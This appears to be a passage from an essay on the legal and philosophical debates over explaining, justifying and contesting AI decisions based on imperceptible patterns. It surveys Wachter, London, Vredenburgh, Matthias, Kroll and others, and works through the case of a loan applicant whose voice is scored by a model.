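School grades come fairly close as a criterion for university admission, despite their biases. Students know years ahead that grades matter, can work to improve them, and can see how they relate to studying.

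In Wachter's view, AI makes these conditions practically impossible to meet. It creates "artificial immutability", in which people cannot change a characteristic because of how a system defines and uses it, rather than because they were born with it. She names five sources of this immutability, and the last column of the table adds whether telling people more would help.

| Source | Why the person lacks control | Would disclosure help? |
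|---|---|---|
| Opacity | She doesn't know the criteria or her group | Yes |
| Vagueness | She knows that her online behaviour counts, but not what counts as good | Yes, if it is detailed |
| Instability | The criteria change or give unpredictable results | Only if the system then stays the same |
| Involuntariness and invisibility | The system records things like eye movements or heartbeat | Hardly |
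| Lack of a social concept | No word or idea exists for what the system measures | Hardly |

Wachter says that transparency will not be enough, because a job applicant does not gain control over her eyes by knowing that a camera tracks them. Disclosure helps least with imperceptible patterns because they combine the last two sources.

### Objections, and a right to reasonable inferences

Whether people can control a criterion is a questionable test of its fairness. Patients have no control over the electrical activity of their hearts, but a doctor who uses it to find heart disease does them no wrong. Some immutable criteria are desirable, as Wachter acknowledges with the example of minimum ages for work. She replies that her theory establishes only that people lack control, not whether using a criterion is justified. This answers the objection, but it also means that a court cannot use the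 theory alone to determine which decisions to forbid.

Giving people control over a criterion can also make it useless for prediction. If lenders announced that they favoured applicants who used capital letters correctly, everyone would soon do so, and the habit would no longer predict anything. Wachter's standard might then lead lenders to use criteria that are harder to manipulate, such as income, which may also be better for applicants.

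Other critics see no legal wrong in arbitrary private decisions. They argue that a private company owes nobody a rational choice and that people can take their business elsewhere, a view Wachter discusses. Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar she cites, also doubts that a single encounter with a bank involves much of a power imbalance. These arguments are much weaker when many companies use the same system, a problem that Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have raised. If each of five lenders wrongly refuses one creditworthy applicant in ten, all five will refuse the same applicant in one case in 100,000 if their errors are unrelated, but in one case in ten if they use the same model.

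Her claim that AI makes good criteria practically impossible is too broad. Amsterdam's Smart Check had 15 named inputs, and staff could read what each one contributed. A developer can also keep a model fixed between updates. The claim is more convincing for groups based on representations or raw signals.

As a remedy, Wachter recommends a "right to reasonable inferences", which she and Brent Mittelstadt had proposed earlier. Before using a system for important decisions, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for inferences, why the inferences are relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards.

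This right would work well for decisions based on imperceptible patterns, because an organisation could meet much of it with evidence about the system as a whole. A hospital could argue that a chest X-ray is an acceptable basis for judging lungs, and use a trial to meet the other requirements. An employer who used the same X-ray to predict diligence should fail to show that it was an acceptable basis, however accurate the model was. But Wachter objects that patients lack control, and this right would not give it to them. The right is also still only her proposal, so claimants cannot yet invoke it.

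### Which duties need an intelligible reason

Suppose a lender records applicants' phone calls and uses a model to refuse those whose voices contain a pattern that predicts default. Nobody can hear the pattern, but independent tests show that the model predicts well.

Even if nobody knows what the model detects in an applicant's voice, the lender can give her the recording and score, as Article 15 of the GDPR requires, and describe how it trained the model and where it set the cut-off. It can publish error rates for different groups, as Article 13 of the AI Act may require, and explain the model's role under Article 86. If women or an ethnic minority fare worse, a court can also compare refusal rates and ask whether the model's accuracy justifies the difference, without knowing what the model detects.

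Even the right to contest the refusal may not require it. An employee could set the score aside and decide again using the applicant's payslips and payment history. This would be a real review because both the employee and the applicant could examine the evidence. It would also raise the question of why the lender needed the voice recording.

The duty to explain the result is harder to meet. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the lender could describe its procedure truthfully and still leave the applicant unable to understand why credit was refused. The CJEU has not said whether that would be enough. American credit law is clearer. As a reason for refusal, "your voice" is probably no more specific than "purchasing history", and "your score was too low" is plainly insufficient. Under the bureau's 2022 reading of the law, a lender that cannot give a more specific reason may not use the model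 to refuse credit, even if the model's predictions are excellent.

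## Arguments over justifying and answering for such decisions

A lender might refuse people because of a pattern in their voices that no one can hear. Whether the law should forbid this depends on whether a record of accurate predictions can take the place of a reason, and on whether the reason is just not yet known or is one that people could never understand.

### Whether people could ever share a machine's concepts

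Fazi (2021), in *Beyond Human*, argues that the search for explanations may rest on a mistake. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain a decision is to convey the abstractions behind it to someone else.
2. Two parties can share abstractions only if they have some experience in common.
3. People and computers have no experience in common.
4. A network's abstractions therefore have no human equivalent, and nobody can translate them.

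Fazi gives the example of a handwritten zero. A person recognises it as an upright oval, while a network relies on patterns of lighter and darker pixels that no programmer would have come up with. Fazi calls these two ways of abstracting "incommensurable", a term that the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend used for scientific theories that lack common terms. Researchers who examine how a network works may find nothing to translate, because its abstractions never had a human version.

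The second premise seems too strong. Physicists have no experience of an electron's spin, yet they explain it to each other with mathematics. People and networks also sometimes arrive at the same quantity, as when one of Waldstein's unnamed retinal features turned out to track the thickness of the retina.

Fazi can reply with a distinction she takes from Kuhn. A term with no equivalent in another language can't be translated, but people can still learn what it means. The origin of the word "incommensurable" in Greek mathematics supports this. No fraction exactly expresses the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side, yet anyone can see which is longer and calculate the ratio to as many decimals as needed. Fazi also limits her claim about missing human representations to the present. Her thesis therefore gives a reason to doubt neat translations, but it doesn't show that any particular pattern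 will stay unexplained.

Boge (2024) raises a similar worry in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, based on evidence about networks in science. He argues that networks develop "functional concept proxies", internal structures that serve some of the functions of a concept. In one experiment he describes, physicists trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated data. When they reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer distinguished it, the network did no better than guessing. It had been using the mass, even though nobody had given it the mass as an input.

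Boge adds that a network could develop such a proxy for a feature that holds across large data sets and predicts well, but that people have no concept of. Scientists would then have successful predictions that they couldn't understand or build theories on. He calls this the Actually Smart Hans problem, because the machine's success, unlike the horse's, would not depend on an accidental cue.

One objection to Boge's argument is that his clearest examples involve concepts physicists already had. Researchers trained a network called SciNet to predict the motion of a pendulum and gave it three internal numbers. One came to track the damping and another the spring constant, while the third hardly varied. Boge replies that the researchers could recognise these quantities only because they knew what to compare the numbers with. Gichoya and colleagues faced the harder case when they studied how models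 detect race in X-rays. They ruled out one named cue after another, and most of the signal remained.

Boge considers the problem contingent and expects methods for interpreting networks to help in part. He mentions an encouraging precedent from the late 1880s, when Johannes Rydberg found a formula that fitted the spacing of spectral lines but lacked the concepts to explain it. Niels Bohr later said that the formula had strongly influenced his 1913 model of the atom.

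Some patterns may have no such concept to discover. Everyone knows that the program in the invented clinic adds up 1,000 values. Unless the 1,000 small differences have a common cause, there is nothing more to find, and people still won't be able to see the total by eye. Even a concept that people do discover may be hard to apply, as the attempt to teach people to tell sex from retinas showed. An explanation could also take 25 years to arrive, as Bohr's did, which is too late for someone whom a lender refuses this year.

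### Whether reliability is enough

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medical systems should not have to justify their recommendations from knowledge of causes. Medicine itself often lacks such knowledge, so rigorous tests of what works are frequently more reliable than theories about why it works. Using a less accurate tool also leads to avoidable illness and death. He concludes that doctors should prefer the more accurate tool if good tests support it, even if nobody can explain its outputs.

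*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus or trend towards one. London's supporters point to paracetamol and to stomach surgery for obesity, which doctors use without fully knowing how they work. A critic replies that a drug's effects usually carry over from a trial to ordinary practice, while a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. One model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many photographs that it could not grade.

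Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures come from the model's data and testing, which good documentation can reveal. They add that a plausible explanation doesn't guarantee that a model will work elsewhere. They are right about that, but an explanation can still warn a hospital in advance. Staff who know that a classifier relies on printed annotations can predict that it will fail where technicians don't print them.

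Another critic in the review compares such models with lithium, which doctors prescribe without a full account of its effects. The doctor at least knows what she took into account, and she can hold back if her patient differs in age or ethnicity from the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen respond that a doctor can compare her patient with a model's training data in the same way. That works for recorded traits, but a patient of typical age and ethnicity may have a scan with an unusual texture that nobody can see.

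Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, support London's side with a theory of knowledge called computational reliabilism. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain how the process works. A doctor is therefore justified in believing an algorithm's output if she has evidence that the algorithm is reliable. That evidence includes checks against known cases, tests under varied conditions, the algorithm's past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

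Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) object in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that justifying belief in an output this way does not by itself morally justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable model gives a patient a 30% chance of dying within a year of an operation. Her doctor may be justified in believing the figure, but whether to operate also depends on what the patient wants from that year. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on an output, and return to this limit in *Response to our reviewers*. Similarly, a reliable model could justify the lender's belief that an applicant is risky, but the lender would still have to justify refusing her on that basis.

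Zerilli and colleagues criticized a double standard in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). People can't observe the workings of their own brains, and their accounts of why they decided something are often unreliable, yet society accepts explanations in terms of their beliefs and aims. Zerilli and colleagues argued that society should therefore expect the same kind of explanation from a machine, rather than a full account of its inner workings.

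Critics can point out that one model may decide every case in a country, whereas a biased judge affects only his own cases. Zerilli's side can answer that this calls for more testing, not deeper explanations. But holding machines to the same standard as people doesn't help the voice model much. If a loan officer refused an applicant because of "something in her voice" and could say no more, an appeal panel would hardly be satisfied.

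*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI more accurate and help doctors justify their decisions. This is plausible when the explanation names a sign the doctor can check. But if the model relies on a pattern people can't perceive, the doctor would be defending a decision with reasons that didn't produce it.

### Reasons owed to the person and to the public

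Other philosophers base the demand for reasons on what institutions owe people. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) argues that institutions such as welfare offices and employers owe explanations to people because they have power over them and people can't easily leave. People need to be able to plan around an institution's decisions and to argue their own case when it treats them badly, which she calls informed self-advocacy. They can do neither without knowing the rules the institution follows and the grounds for those rules.

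Kroll objects that an individual right to explanation ignores effects on whole groups, often fails to make the decision understandable, and leaves the imbalance of power unchanged. An auditor who can examine 10,000 records might protect people better than a letter of explanation to each person would. Vredenburgh's supporters can reply that an auditor doesn't know what each person knows about themselves. The amputee in the home care assessment, for example, could have corrected the entry at once if he had known that it affected the result.

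A truthful letter about an imperceptible pattern would not enable anyone to argue their case. On Vredenburgh's view, an institution that people can't avoid would therefore need a strong justification for deciding by such a pattern, or would have to give them another effective way to do so.

Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that officials also owe explanations to the political community. Power over people is acceptable only if the right body exercises it through proper procedures. Citizens must be able to check this, and they can't if officials are unable to explain the tools they use. The duty applies even if no affected person asks for an explanation.

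Lazar has a good answer to the suggestion that citizens could judge by results instead, as Amsterdam's published error rates allowed them to do. Citizens can learn from results how often an office is right, but not whether it decided on permitted grounds. A fraud model might perform well because it detects ethnic origin in people's voices, and its accuracy would not reveal this. Comparing results between ethnic groups could reveal it, so statistics can meet part of Lazar's demand.

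### Where medicine differs from punishment and benefits

London's argument works best when a doctor and her patient both want the patient to recover, the patient can decline treatment, and a later test shows whether the model was right. These conditions are often missing in lending, welfare and criminal justice. The institution's interests may conflict with the person's, and the decision can prevent anyone from finding out whether it was correct.

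Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and a lender refuses 300, of whom 240 would have repaid. The lender will learn how many of the other 700 default, but it can discover the 240 mistakes only by lending to some of the people its model rejects. A court that keeps a man in prison likewise never learns whether he would have reoffended if released. Reliability is therefore harder to establish in these fields, which weakens a defence that rests on reliability alone.

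Punishment is supposed to respond to what someone did, so even a perfect forecast of future crimes from a brain scan would not show that a defendant deserved a longer sentence for a past crime. With welfare benefits, the law entitles everyone who meets the conditions, and officials can usually check these against documents. A well-tested pattern might justify checking someone's file, much as an ECG alert justifies an ultrasound scan. It can't justify refusing the benefit, because officials can use the file to find out whether the person qualifies.

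This distinction does not match the division between professions exactly. If 30 patients need urgent appointments and a hospital has ten, the patients' interests conflict, and a woman with a low score loses out much as a refused applicant does. It also takes years to find out whether a prediction of five-year cancer risk was right. By contrast, a bank's fraud alert that a customer can clear with one phone call is more like a screening test than a prison sentence.

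### Who is responsible when nobody foresaw the error

Andreas Matthias introduced a well-known problem about blame in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004):

1. A person is responsible for harm only if she could have foreseen and controlled what caused it.
2. A machine that learns may follow rules that its makers did not write and that its operators cannot predict.
3. For some of the harm that such machines cause, therefore, nobody is responsible.

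He thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

Many replies trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and drive. A hospital can't foresee which patients a model will be wrong about, but it can foresee that there will be some, and it chose to use the model anyway. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on how people decide to assign responsibility, not on how complex the technology is.

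Kroll goes further, arguing that whoever puts a system to use has judged it good enough for the purpose, so others can ask what that judgement was based on. In his view, using inadequate technology and then calling it inscrutable is malpractice. He points out that doctors can't foresee every outcome either, yet the law punishes those who fall below an accepted standard of care.

Matthias's supporters can respond with a case in which everyone met that standard. A hospital tests a model on 20,000 of its own patients, monitors the results by group and tells its doctors the error rate. The model then misses a tumour because of a rare texture. Nobody was careless, so there may be nobody to blame. The same is true when a well-tested drug has a rare side effect, yet the law can still require compensation. Accountability in Bovens's sense doesn't require blame either. So there is a real gap in blame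 in some cases, but the gap in accountability is much smaller.

Kroll's standard is hard to apply to patterns people can't perceive. He would reject a credit model that relied on the quality of applicants' clothes, even if the correlation was strong, because dressing well doesn't make anyone creditworthy. A reviewer can apply this test only if she knows that the model relies on clothes. If it relies on an inaudible pattern in applicants' voices, she can't tell whether that pattern is more like clothing or income. Kroll could reply that a lender that can't make this check hasn't established that its model is fit for lending. That reply is consistent, but it means his position supports banning some systems as well as holding their owners responsible.

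### Partial accounts and public refusal

In *Cloud Ethics*, Amoore (2020) doubts that anyone can give a complete account of an algorithm. *Louise Amoore, Cloud Ethics*, a review by Jeffery (2021), sets out Amoore's reasons. Thousands of past interactions shape a model, many engineers update it, and it often includes algorithms that other people wrote, so no single person is the author of its effects. Similarly, when a surgeon operates with a robot, neither acts alone. Human decisions are also partly opaque, so Amoore treats opacity as the condition under which all ethics and politics take place. She wants people to argue about a model's weights, because changing them can change how many innocent people a system flags.

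If nobody is the author of a decision, everyone involved may have an excuse not to answer for it. Jeffery praises the book for not offering policy recommendations, but a refused applicant still needs to know whom to write to. Amoore's view allows an answer, because an organisation can be accountable for work that has no single author. Kroll wants a record of the assumptions, rejected alternatives and tests behind a model, rather than a complete account of how it works, and this record is also partial. Amoore and Kroll disagree less about what a hospital should disclose than about how far disclosure can settle the matter.

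In *Algorithmic Reason*, Aradau and Blanke (2022) argue that the usual forms of accountability leave a system in place. When critics expose errors, companies treat them as faults to repair. Microsoft, for example, reported that it had cut its facial recognition software's errors on people with darker skin by up to 20 times. Explanations mainly encourage people to trust the software. Neither repairs nor explanations address whether anyone should use the system at all, so people also need what they call accountability through refusal, which ranges from everyday objections to lawsuits and bans.

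Guo Bing, a Chinese law professor, had an annual pass to a safari park in Hangzhou. He sued the park when it replaced its fingerprint check with facial recognition. The courts ordered it to delete his facial data and repay his fee. He kept appealing because he wanted the courts to decide whether a zoo had any right to collect people's facial data.

Few people are as well equipped to refuse as a law professor, and nobody can refuse a voice analysis they don't know about. Public hostility can also be mistaken, and a campaign might end a heart-screening programme that saves lives. Aradau and Blanke's idea allows narrower refusals, so patients could accept a model for screening but reject its use in setting insurance prices. Refusal also suits imperceptible patterns because people can refuse a model without knowing what it detects.

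### Five grounds that do not require the feature

Suppose Ruth, who is 61, applies by phone for a loan of €8,000. The lender's model estimates from her voice that she has a 23% risk of default, and the lender refuses everyone above 20%. Nobody can hear what in her voice led to the estimate. Ruth can still challenge the data, the choice of what to predict, the model's reliability for people like her, the stability of her result, and the lender's right to use such a system.

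Ruth starts with the data and obtains the recording. Her son speaks for 15 of its 40 seconds, because he had taken the phone to spell their address. The lender has to score her voice alone, and the estimate falls to 22%, which is still above the limit. This kind of challenge takes little effort and requires no explanation of how the model works, but it helps only if the data are wrong and the error affected the decision.

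She then asks what the lender means by "default". The training data counts any payment more than 30 days late in the first year as a default. Of every 100 borrowers with that label, 60 eventually repaid everything. If the same proportion applies to Ruth, her risk of not repaying is 22% × 0.4, or about 9%. Kroll would call this a question of construct validity, whether a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. The lender may answer that late payments also cost money, but it then has to say how much, and whether that cost justifies a limit of 20%.

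Ruth has had surgery on her vocal cords, so she also asks how well the model works for people with voice disorders. To test the model, the lender lent to everyone for six months regardless of their scores. The model would have refused 10% of all the borrowers who repaid, but 25% (10 of 40) of those with voice disorders. If the true rate for them were also 10%, a result at least this high would occur only about once in 200 tests. This gives the lender a good reason not to rely on Ruth's score, though it doesn't prove that she would repay. If the test had included only four such people, the lender would have had no useful evidence either way, and it should not be allowed to treat that lack of evidence as proof that the model is reliable.

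It is hard to decide who counts as "like Ruth", because she is also a woman, a bookkeeper and over 60. Each further trait makes the group smaller, and an applicant who tries enough groups will eventually find one with poor results by chance. Boge describes a measure that doesn't require naming groups. Researchers use the network's own representation to calculate how far an image lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data. Slight changes to images far from these neighbours easily produced errors. The lender could test whether the same is true of recordings and, if so, set aside scores for voices unlike any in its data.

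To check stability, Ruth calls again the next day, and this time her score is 17%. The lender also retrains the model 20 times on different samples of the same data, because equally accurate models can give different results for the same person. Eleven versions refuse her and nine accept her. Kroll considers it malpractice to build a system that can't reproduce its results when it should. This lender's system might meet that standard, since the same recording always gets the same score. Ruth objects that her result depends on which day she called and which sample the lender happened to draw. Even if all 20 versions had refused her, they could all have been wrong, because they learned from the same labels.

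Ruth's last challenge is whether a lender may judge people by their voices at all, which resembles Guo's question about the zoo. Suppose a model using payslips and payment history has an AUC of 0.76, and adding the voice raises it to 0.78. A reliabilist might accept this if the tests were good. Ruth can argue that the gain is too small to justify using a criterion that she can't examine or change and that may carry information about illness or ethnic origin. Wachter's proposed right to reasonable inferences would require the lender to answer this objection before using the system.

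The remedy depends on the ground for the challenge. An error in the data entitles Ruth to a new score. If the ground is poor reliability or an unstable result, the lender should set the score aside and decide from her payslips. If she successfully challenges the target or the lender's right to use the system, the lender has to change how it treats everyone.

Ruth has her own medical history, but she needs the lender's cooperation to obtain almost all of the other evidence. Retraining a model 20 times could easily cost more than the lender would earn on an €8,000 loan, so the lender is unlikely to do it for her case alone. A regulator could require the lender to train the 20 versions once, score every applicant with all of them, and tell people when the versions disagree.
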